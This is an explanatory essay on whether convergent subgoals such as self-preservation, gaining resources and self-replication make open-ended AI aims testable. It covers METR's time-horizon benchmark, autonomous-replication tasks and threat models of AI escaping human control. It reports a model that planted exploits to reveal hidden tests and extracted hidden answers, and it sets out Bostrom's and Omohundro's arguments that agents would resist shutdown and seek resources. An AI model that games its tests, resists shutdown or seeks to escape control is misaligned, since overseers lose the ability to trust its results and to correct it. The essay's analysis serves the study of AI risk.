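# Whether instrumental subgoals turn open-ended aims into checkable tasks

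## Open-ended aims, subgoals and checkable tasks

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues an aim over many steps. It issues a command, reads the result, and chooses the next command based on it. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how capable these agents are, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a capable enough agent might do serious harm, for instance by copying itself to machines that nobody supervises. They test agents mostly on tasks whose success a program can confirm. The aims that people fear, such as "escape human control", come with no such check, and it isn't obvious what we can infer from a good score on programming exercises about an agent's ability to achieve them.

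A *checkable task* has a success condition, fixed in advance, that a program or an observer can apply without further judgment. An example is fixing a broken program so that it passes all forty of its tests. An *open-ended aim* has no agreed test of when, or how well, an agent has achieved it. If an agent is told to become influential, two fair-minded observers could watch it for a year and disagree about whether it had succeeded, because they might differ on whom it should influence, by when, and whether notoriety counts.

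A *final aim* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. A *subgoal* is a state that an agent tries to reach because it helps with a further aim; much of the literature calls such goals "instrumental". A subgoal can be far more exact than the aim behind it. For example, an agent that wants influence might first seek a large following, which anyone can check by reading a follower count. A *convergent subgoal* is useful for a wide range of final aims. The standard examples are staying in operation and gaining resources, because an agent that is switched off, or has no money or computing power left, can seldom make much progress toward any aim.

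An agent with an open-ended aim still has to choose among subgoals, such as gaining followers, raising money or getting access to one senator, and notice when its plan has stopped working. *Planning judgment* is the ability to choose which subgoals to pursue, in what order, and when to drop or change them. A *component test* can leave this ability out because it covers only one step of a larger task, chosen by the tester, such as getting a given account to 10,000 followers. An *end-to-end test* gives the agent only the overall aim and lets it choose the steps. This tests planning judgment too, but when the aim is open-ended, there is no agreed way to mark the result.

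### Four properties of a "verifiable" task

People who call a task "verifiable" may mean that it has an exact success condition, that the work is easy to check as it proceeds, that developers can easily train a model on it, or, more loosely, that it is the sort of task that is easy for computers. A task can have some of these properties without the others.

Winning a particular seat at the next election has an exact success condition, but it can be checked only once, when it is too late to change anything. The repair job's forty tests run in seconds, so the agent can try a fix, see that 31 pass, and try another. This makes the repair job an *easy-to-verify task*, a checkable task whose check the agent itself can run often and with little effort while it works.

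A task can be hard even when its answers are easy to check. One example is finding two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 works, but finding the pair takes longer. The obvious method is to try every candidate up to the square root, because the smaller factor can't be larger than that. For 8,051 the search stops before 90, but for a 600-digit number it could run to about 10^300 candidates. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but nobody has published one that can factor a 600-digit product of two large, well-chosen primes on existing computers, even though checking a proposed answer still takes only one multiplication.

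Factoring also shows that a check can be exact and take little compute but still give almost no guidance. The check rejects a wrong candidate without indicating whether the next guess should be higher or lower.

Conversely, many tasks are fairly easy to do passably but have no exact check. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that it is very hard to write code that verifies whether a piece of fiction is any good. Summaries are also hard to check with code, though language models have written acceptable ones for years.

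| Task | Exact success condition | Cheap to check during the work | Easy to train on | Easy to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program pass supplied tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program |
| Factor a 600-digit product of two large primes | Yes | Yes, but with no hint after a failure | No, since attempts never succeed | No |
| Win a particular seat at the next election | Yes | No | No, since results are rare and slow | No |
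| Summarise an article well | No | No | Harder, since someone must grade | Yes, to a passable standard |

### Training on checked outcomes

Ease of training matters because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A developer collects many problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem several times. The program scores each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps behind the successes more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the developer can run the cycle as often as the computing budget allows.

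Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, quickly and at low cost, and at least some attempts must succeed. If every attempt scores 0, there is no success to make more probable, so large factoring problems would be useless for training. Choosing a new research direction is a poor fit because someone would have to judge thousands of choices, and it may take years to learn whether each was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, uses that example and credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics.

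In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that over the first part of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25%. They attribute these gains to reasoning models and say they came largely without bigger training runs. But both tests have answers fixed in advance, so the scores don't measure how much less the models improved at tasks nobody can mark automatically.

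Any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, which complicates testing. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon work wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that evaluators who want gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

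### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, publishes what is probably the most cited chart of progress in AI agents. It shows each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates. Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, and the team recorded success or failure. Finally they fitted a curve for each model:

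p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of roughly 24 minutes, and on the same curve it would finish about 20% of ten-hour tasks.

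The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model picks the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task involves a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the model has to speed up a trading simulator, with a target of thirtyfold. Rein described a task much like factoring, in which the model has to find two inputs that give the same output when run through a modified version of an old hashing algorithm. Anyone can check a proposed pair by running the algorithm on both inputs.

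Programs score all of these tasks. When a task's result is a number, the team sets a success threshold in advance, such as the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Kwa and colleagues concede that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments", a passage Witkin quotes against them in *Against the METR graph*. The concession supports a wider objection that benchmarks favour problems for which somebody already knows what counts as a solution. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

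Readers have taken the horizon to mean several things that it doesn't, and the January note goes through them:

- A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours. It refers to four hours of human labour, which the model usually gets through much faster.
- It doesn't mean that people can hand over every task under four hours. Half of the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or more.
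- It doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics came out similar, but for operating a computer by sight they were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- It isn't precise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The note's author puts more weight on the slope of the trend than on any single model's value. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. Newsroom America, writing in November 2026, gives a doubling time of four months.

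### Where the measure stands

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and it is running short of them. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, got an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval that, as Lee points out, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

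Other weaknesses matter more for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, it disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

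Models can also cheat on checkable tasks, because even an exact success condition covers only what the program checks, which can differ from what the tester wanted. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs.

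METR has started to widen its tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

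AI companies' internal figures are also well below the chart's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap probably comes from how task length is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR's task lengths are closer to contractors' time. If company staff estimate in maintainers' time, the benchmark horizons are still about two to eight times longer after adjusting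 for this.

Whether scores on checkable tasks are good evidence of danger depends on whether dangerous undertakings can be divided into steps with exact success conditions. If escaping human control can be divided this way (get the password, copy the files, pay for the server, keep the process running), rising scores are a direct warning. If it can't, or if dividing it takes good planning judgment, the scores may overstate the danger, because an agent that can finish every step a tester sets might not know which steps to attempt. They may also understate it, because a suite of programming tasks doesn't test whether an agent can talk a tired administrator into granting access, and an agent could be very good at that without any change in its time horizon.

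## The case that convergent subgoals are checkable tasks

One reply to the worry about open-ended aims is that testers don't need to know what an agent is ultimately after, because they can test whether it can achieve the convergent subgoals. In full, the argument has four steps:

1. A capable goal-directed agent with almost any final aim benefits from staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its options open.
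2. Each of these has a clear success condition. The process is still running or it isn't, and the account holds the money or it doesn't.
3. An agent that achieves them is dangerous, whatever it later does with them.
4. So skill at checkable tasks is evidence of dangerous capability, even when the agent's final aim is vague.

This argument combines claims from several papers, none of which contains all four steps. Years before anyone built agents on large language models, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued for premise 1. Most of the support for premises 2 and 3 comes from METR, whose *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a dangerous agent would have to be able to do. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*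 (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) gives a reason to accept the conclusion for very capable agents. Some of the hedges in these papers weaken the argument.

### Why different aims would lead to the same subgoals

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot plays no chess once someone has turned it off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off. The reasoning doesn't depend on chess or on the designer having given the robot any fear of shutdown. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued similarly that space, time, free energy and matter help with "almost all goals". He also expected a system whose goals favoured changing its own code to treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve.

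Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and predicted them in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". But he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his claim applies when designers don't try to prevent them.

Bostrom's version is more cautious. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five, most of them with exceptions:

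- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can act to bring its goal about. Even agents that place no value on survival for its own sake would care about it to some degree as a means, "under a fairly wide range of conditions". A software agent that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy.
- **Goal-content integrity.** This means keeping one's final aims unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present aims if it still has them later. An agent might still change them to win trust, for instance by making it a final aim to keep its promises.
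- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.
- **Technological perfection.** More efficient ways of turning inputs into useful outputs help with many aims, provided that they are worth the cost of getting them and learning to use them.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal. An agent without cheap ways to gather or use them may not find it worth the effort, and rivals may already have taken what there is.

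Premise 1 also includes keeping options open, which isn't on Bostrom's list. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) credits it to Turner and colleagues, who worked out formal conditions under which seeking power is the best strategy. Fourie also describes the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited.

Bostrom was mainly considering a hypothetical superintelligence, because he thought more intelligent agents were more likely to recognise what would help them. A present-day agent might benefit from more money without realising it. Premise 1 is only about what would benefit the agent, so this doesn't refute it, but we can't infer from it alone that a given agent will try to get the money.

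He also warned that convergence doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. We might foresee that it will seek resources, but not how. This is less of a problem for someone testing the agent than for someone guarding against it, because a tester can check an account balance without foreseeing how the agent will raise it.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many aims by keeping the person out of trouble. Filing a return is also a convergent subgoal that is simple to check, by finding out whether the tax office has the form.

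### Stages that an observer can check

Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could support themselves, make copies of themselves and handle new difficulties. They called this *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA) and defined it as the ability to do four things without human help. Three of the four have an end state that an observer could check. The middle column below lists a possible check for each, and the last column lists a related task from their suite of 12.

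| Ability | A possible check | Related task in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | The balance has risen | Set up a Bitcoin wallet that is ready for payments |
| Use money or other resources to get more computing power | The new server responds | Set up a language model on a rented server, with an account supplied |
| Install itself on new systems and improve itself | The copy answers a prompt, though improvement needs a further measure | Write a script that restarts the agent when its machine restarts |
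| Recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another | No end state to check | No task of its own |

The team wrote the marking criteria for each task in advance. For example, an agent asked to list the ten most-read BBC articles had "partially completed" the task if it found any correct titles on the BBC News homepage. A person applied the criteria, but the tasks can still be called checkable as long as the criteria leave nothing to that person's judgment.

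Tasks involving other people were harder to set up this way. In one, the agent had to obtain a student's login details by email. The student had agreed to take part, but the overseers intercepted the agent's messages and simulated the student's replies, following written instructions. The end state was still clearly defined, since the agent either had the details or didn't, but whether it got them depended partly on how the overseers played the student.

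Noticing that a strategy has failed, by contrast, has no end state of its own. An observer can see it only in how the agent does its other tasks, and it is a large part of planning judgment. The team that did the most to turn this danger into tasks therefore included in its definition an ability that premise 2 doesn't cover.

Kinniment and colleagues left escape out of their definition of ARA. An agent could count as capable of ARA without being able to break out of its developer's control or steal its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. They wanted the threshold to be useful even if somebody else had leaked or stolen the weights, so their four abilities describe what an agent could do once it was outside its developer's control.

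### What makes such an agent dangerous

Premise 3 is that an agent with these abilities is dangerous whatever its final aim. Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system can replicate and adapt, it may become much harder to put a limit on what it could do. An evaluator would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies and train more capable successors. At that scale, even unsophisticated crimes such as ransomware could do great harm. This reasoning doesn't require guessing the agent's final aim, and it also covers an agent that a criminal has deliberately started.

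This is a weaker claim than premise 3, though. Being unable to put a limit on a risk is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the agent is dangerous. The danger also depends on how many resources the agent has. An agent with $50 and one rented server has stayed in operation and gained resources, but the server's owner could probably stop it by closing an account. Premise 3 is much more plausible for an agent with thousands of copies on machines that nobody has identified.

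A different defence of premise 3 starts from the agent's motives. Barnett and Gillen argue that people also want resources and power, so an AI with aims that conflict with ours would compete directly with us. Because people can fight back, it would also have a strong incentive to disempower them. Bostrom similarly concludes that a superintelligence whose only final aim is to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to remove threats to itself.

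A modest aim does not necessarily make an agent safer. In Bostrom's example, an agent has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as the extra checks had no downside and it had nothing better to do. These arguments are about very capable agents, however, and show more about what such an agent would have reason to do than about whether a present-day agent could do it.

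### Why a short, checkable list matters

Nobody could write a test for every aim an agent might have, but Bostrom discusses only five convergent goals, and METR's definition of ARA has four parts. An agent may not need all of these, since one with stolen computing power has less need to earn money. Testers can also examine the abilities separately. In many threat models, gaining resources and self-replication are independent, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), so a tester can supply the computing power and test only the copying.

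A short list of subgoals may also leave the agent with less to plan. If it needs money to rent a server, and a server to run a copy of itself, it can do these things in only a few sensible orders. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore say that component tests' failure to measure planning judgment matters less than it seems.

Developers can also train models on checkable subgoals. Kinniment and colleagues warned that someone might *fine-tune* a model (train it further) directly on ARA tasks. They thought that training for another purpose, such as making the model a helpful assistant, might also improve these abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits some subgoals better than others. A program can check in seconds whether a newly installed model answers a prompt, but income usually comes slowly and depends on other people.

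Kinniment and colleagues said that their tests put no upper limit on the risk from a model, partly because later fine-tuning or better tools might turn an agent that had failed into one that would pass.

### From a good score to a dangerous capability

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than ARA. They were fairly confident that an agent capable of ARA in the real world could solve most or all of the 12 tasks, so an agent that failed most of them was probably not capable of ARA. They drew that conclusion about their own agents in 2023. Step 4 of the argument instead infers danger from success on the tasks, and that inference is less secure.

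Bayes' rule shows how much less secure. Let D mean that an agent is capable of ARA and S that it passes the tests. Suppose that every capable agent passes, and let q be the probability that an agent which isn't capable passes anyway. Then:

P(D | S) = P(D) / (P(D) + q · (1 − P(D)))

Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we think there is a 10% chance the agent is capable of ARA. If q is 20%, a pass raises this to about 36%. If q is 80%, a pass raises it only to about 12%. A pass is evidence in both cases, so step 4 is true as worded, but in the second case the evidence is too weak to be of much use. An agent that can do each step when told to, but can't combine the steps unaided, would make q high. There is no agreed figure for q, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among its aims.

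### Hard tasks and new obstacles

Barnett and Gillen give a reason to expect q to be low when the tests are hard enough. Their report is about AI systems that could carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, but present it as their own view, not MIRI's.

Nobody can give an AI a list of the actions that will cure cancer, because nobody knows them. We can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The AI would meet obstacles that its developers hadn't foreseen, and it couldn't have memorised a response to each, since there are too many and some are new. It would have to work out new strategies as it went, which would require a way to recognise which actions lead toward the outcome. Barnett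 and Gillen conclude that an AI capable of such projects will behave approximately as if it were pursuing outcomes, and will change its approach when something blocks it.

They also give a formal condition for a goal that depends only on outcomes:

I(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the agent's early actions, s for the later state of the world, and g for whether the agent achieved the goal. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and ε is a small number. The condition is that once we know the later state, knowing the agent's early actions adds almost no information about whether it succeeded. The goal of having a certain sum in an account meets this condition, but "always act kindly" doesn't. A goal that meets it can still be slow and expensive to check, as a cure for cancer would be.

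If Barnett and Gillen are right, an agent can't do hard tasks without choosing its own steps and revising them, so any agent that does such tasks has planning judgment. A high score on tests of hard tasks would then be strong evidence that an agent can plan, because few agents could pass without that ability.

The argument supports a much weaker conclusion when the tests are easier. Barnett and Gillen say that an AI could write relatively simple code and still be safe, and that models of GPT-4's generation often failed to act in a goal-directed way when they met new obstacles. They also expect an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles to overcome another only if the new one is "in roughly the same reference class as the first hundred". Repairing a program does require an agent to find its own way to a stated outcome, on a small scale. But a failing software test and a suspicious administrator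 may be too different for success with one to be much evidence of success with the other.

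## The case that choosing the subgoals is the hard part

Critics of the argument from convergent subgoals can accept that a program can check whether an agent has rented a server or raised $10,000. They object that an agent with an open-ended aim has to work out for itself that it needs a server next, and a tester who writes "rent a server" into the instructions has already done that work. A good score would then be weak evidence of planning judgment, and an agent without that judgment probably wouldn't get far with an aim like escaping human control.

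### Why checkable problems may be easier

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), Adam Scholl criticised METR's time horizon, and much of his criticism applies to any benchmark. He calls a problem *benchmarkable* if someone can write a precise, automatic test for it. The person writing the test has to know exactly what would count as a solution. Often they also know what would count as progress, so they can score closer attempts higher.

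Scholl suspects that benchmarkable problems tend to be easier than others, all else equal. People can usually describe a solution in advance if it is close to what they already know, but if it takes a large leap, they may not know what they were looking for until they find it. Before Claude Shannon discovered information theory, nobody could have written an automatic test for its discovery, because nobody knew what such a theory would have to contain.

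Scholl presents this as a tendency with many exceptions and gives no data for it. Some famous open problems in mathematics have exact success conditions but are extremely hard, and the same is true of factoring a 600-digit number. He suspects the open problems owe much of their fame to those exact conditions, which make it easy to list them or offer a prize for them.

He also expects AI systems to do unusually well on benchmarkable problems, because developers can train on any criterion that a program can apply. This is the more serious problem for testers. If checkable tasks were only easier on average, testers could pick harder ones, but that won't help for long if developers then train on those.

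Scholl doubts that a single scale of difficulty makes sense. Shannon spent about five years on information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Convergent subgoals also involve different kinds of difficulty. Copying files to a server is a programming task, but keeping the server may depend on persuading its owner not to close the account.

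Part of Scholl's criticism is out of date. He described models that could complete tasks of over an hour, and he called most of METR's tasks very simple. By spring 2026 the longest time horizon was roughly 16 hours. But the tasks behind that figure still had exact success conditions, so the increase doesn't resolve his objection to relying on such tasks.

### Replies to Scholl

One commenter on Scholl's essay compared the time horizon to *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers add data and computing power. Nobody has shown from first principles why smaller errors should go along with so many useful abilities, but they do, so a trend can be worth following before anyone has a theory of it. Scholl answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them, and that even their implications for when particular abilities will arrive are unclear.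 He allows that a test can predict something it barely resembles, and gives the example of Raven's Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns.

The most useful evidence comes from METR's own paper, in which Kwa and colleagues rated their 104 longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work messier, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, with success about 8 percentage points lower for each additional factor. But the trend in performance over time was similar for messier and less messy tasks.

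If that pattern holds generally, messiness delays an ability but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an agent's horizon is 16 times shorter on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and both horizons double every four months. The messy horizon is four doublings behind, so it would reach the length of today's tidy horizon in 16 months.

We can't be confident that the pattern holds generally, because the tasks weren't very messy. They averaged 3.2 of 16 messiness factors and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Escaping human control would presumably score high too, since it involves an unfamiliar situation and people who react in real time. Scholl also objected that real problems often require new ideas, which he didn't see among the factors.

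Another commenter argued that long tasks already test planning. The number of possible sequences of steps grows very quickly with a task's length, so anyone who finishes a long task must have some way of avoiding the bad ones. This is a good reply to the claim that checkable tasks leave out planning judgment entirely. For example, an agent that has to speed up a trading simulator thirtyfold is given the target but has to work out the steps itself.

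However, as another commenter pointed out, some long coding tasks require several original ideas, while others are routine. An agent might get much better at the routine ones, such as setting up and running machine-learning experiments, without getting better at choosing which experiments to run. Longer horizons are therefore some evidence of better planning, but they don't show how much of the improvement is in planning.

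### Precise enough to train on

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about training in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They argue that benchmark tasks, which need a precise specification and an automatic check, are therefore also precise enough to optimise for. Some evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, are also used for reinforcement learning. Keeping the test tasks out of the training data doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the model may still have trained on very similar tasks.

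If they're right, training raises q, the probability that an agent incapable of ARA passes the tests anyway, because the agent gets better at the steps testers score while its ability to choose steps may stay the same.

But the same argument is also a reason to worry about convergent subgoals. If a growing bank balance is precise enough to test, developers could train agents to make money, and the agents would get better at it. Their scores would be misleading only if someone took them as evidence of something else, such as knowing when money is worth pursuing.

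Kapoor and colleagues also think benchmarks can understate what agents can do. An agent may fail a task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, even though it could have done everything else. Long attempts are also expensive. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having the company's agents build a C compiler, so a benchmark with hundreds of such tasks would be impractical.

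Benchmarks also measure average performance, which can be far below what an agent achieves with a generous budget and some human help. The agent's best performance matters when assessing potential harm, because a criminal could help it, for example by solving a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings. In their first trial, an agent published a simple app in Apple's App Store.

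### Well structured in the small, ill structured in the large

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, offered an explanation for why choosing among steps can be hard even when every step is easy to check. He listed six conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem *well structured* and treated them as matters of degree. Only one is about checking the result. The table applies all six to the repair job from earlier and to a convergent subgoal.

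| Simon's condition | Make a program pass its forty tests | Hold $1 million in a given account |
|---|---|---|
| A definite test of any solution, which a machine could apply | Yes | Yes |
| A way to represent the start, the goal and every state in between | Yes, as versions of the code | No |
| A way to represent every possible move | Yes, as edits | No, since a move could be anything from day trading to fraud |
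| A way to represent everything the solver might learn about the problem | Mostly | No |
| Completely accurate knowledge of what each action does in the outside world | Mostly doesn't arise | No, since customers and markets are hard to predict |
| All of this with a practicable amount of computing | Usually | No |

So raising $1 million is checkable but ill structured in every other respect. Premise 2 of the argument from convergent subgoals concerns only the first row.

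Simon's main example is an architect designing an original house. At the start, the architect has no definite test of a good design and no list of all the possible forms and materials. The architect makes progress by dividing the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. The heating problem is fairly exact, which is to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, given how quickly the walls lose heat. The architect is working on a subproblem like this most of the time, so Simon calls the whole problem well structured in the small but ill structured in the large.

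Bringing up the right piece of a problem at the right moment is separate from solving any of the pieces. Someone can size the boiler correctly without asking whether it will be too noisy for the bedroom next to it. Simon assigned this work to a separate part of his model, a "noticing and evoking mechanism". While another part solves the current problem, this mechanism looks for familiar features in the situation, retrieves relevant knowledge from memory, and can interrupt the work to add a new requirement or subgoal.

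A house design can go wrong even if the architect solves each piece correctly. A later decision may undo an earlier solution without the architect noticing, or the architect may overlook an important requirement. The order of the steps also matters, because starting with the facade leads to a different house than starting with the rooms.

Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. About fourteen departments each had a fairly well-structured job, such as positioning the guns or arranging the engines. Late in the process, they usually found that their requirements overlapped and couldn't all be met, so they agreed on compromises at conferences. Testing each department on its own job wouldn't have shown whether the departments could reach a good compromise.

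People who think that checkable subgoals are enough can also quote Simon. He wrote the paper to argue that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he saw no reason to think that AI systems would need a new kind of mechanism for ill-structured ones. He also rejected the claim that the "real" problem solving is giving a problem its structure. He and Allen Newell had earlier replied that if this were true, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the structure would carry over to the rest. But he granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

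The reply to that claim is strongest for recurring tasks. An agent that has rented hundreds of servers doesn't need to work out the steps again, but one that has never had to get past its developer's security staff would have a lot to work out.

Simon also noted that the programs of his day lacked a very large memory of knowledge they could use to revise the problem as they worked. Large language models arguably have such a memory, since developers train them on an enormous amount of text. This is a reason to think that planning judgment could improve without a new kind of mechanism. It doesn't show that current agents have much of that judgment, because an agent can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it when it matters.

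### Deciding what would count as success

Simon's architect at least knows that the result should be a house. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described problems in which even the goal is in dispute. They called these *wicked problems* and took their examples from social policy, such as reducing street crime. Unlike a game of chess, a wicked problem has no stopping rule. A planner trying to reduce crime could always do more, and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Attempts also have lasting effects, so a city that has built a motorway in the wrong place can't simply try again.

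An open-ended aim has no stopping rule, so it is hard to say whether an agent has achieved it. That doesn't make the agent safer, because an agent that can't tell when it has enough money might keep collecting it. The lasting effects of an agent's actions are a stronger reason to think that planning judgment matters. If a developer catches an agent copying itself, the agent may not get a second chance, so it can't rely on trying every plan to find a good one.

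Philosophers have described a related difficulty in human decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, people often want things like a successful career without being clear about what that would require. They have to make the aim more precise before they can look for means to it, and there are no straightforward criteria for doing this well. The article credits the point to Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson.

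In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, Wiggins (1980) distinguished two ways something can serve an aim. A painkiller is a means to relieving pain because it causes the relief. Other things are what Wiggins calls *constituents* of an aim, because they count in themselves as achieving it, wholly or in part. For someone who wants a successful career in law, a degree is a means, while doing work that other lawyers respect might be part of that success.

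An agent that wants influence faces the same question about its 10,000 followers. It should give them up once they stop leading to anything else if they are only a means, but keep them if having them is part of what influence is. The agent can't settle this by checking its follower count. How it should make one aim precise also depends on its other aims, which may conflict with each other. Richardson's 1986 dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, gives this as a reason why making an aim precise isn't always easy, and asks how anyone can avoid doing it arbitrarily.

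The difficulty of choosing subgoals is an obstacle to achieving an open-ended aim well, but it may not be much of an obstacle to gaining power. Convergent subgoals are useful for a wide range of final aims, so they should also be useful for many precise versions of one vague aim. An agent seeking influence could raise money before deciding what influence means, or it could choose a definition arbitrarily. An agent that effectively pursues a foolish definition may do as much harm as one that chose its definition wisely.

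### What the view still has to show

Good scores on checkable tasks are weak evidence of danger only if current agents are short of planning judgment and need it to do serious harm. Simon and the philosophers explain why planning judgment is a separate ability, but they don't show that either condition holds.

A simple model shows how much a shortage could matter. Suppose that an undertaking takes n steps. At each step, the agent chooses a suitable action with probability c and then completes it with probability s. If the steps are independent and any bad choice or failure ends the attempt, then:

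P(success) = (c · s)^n

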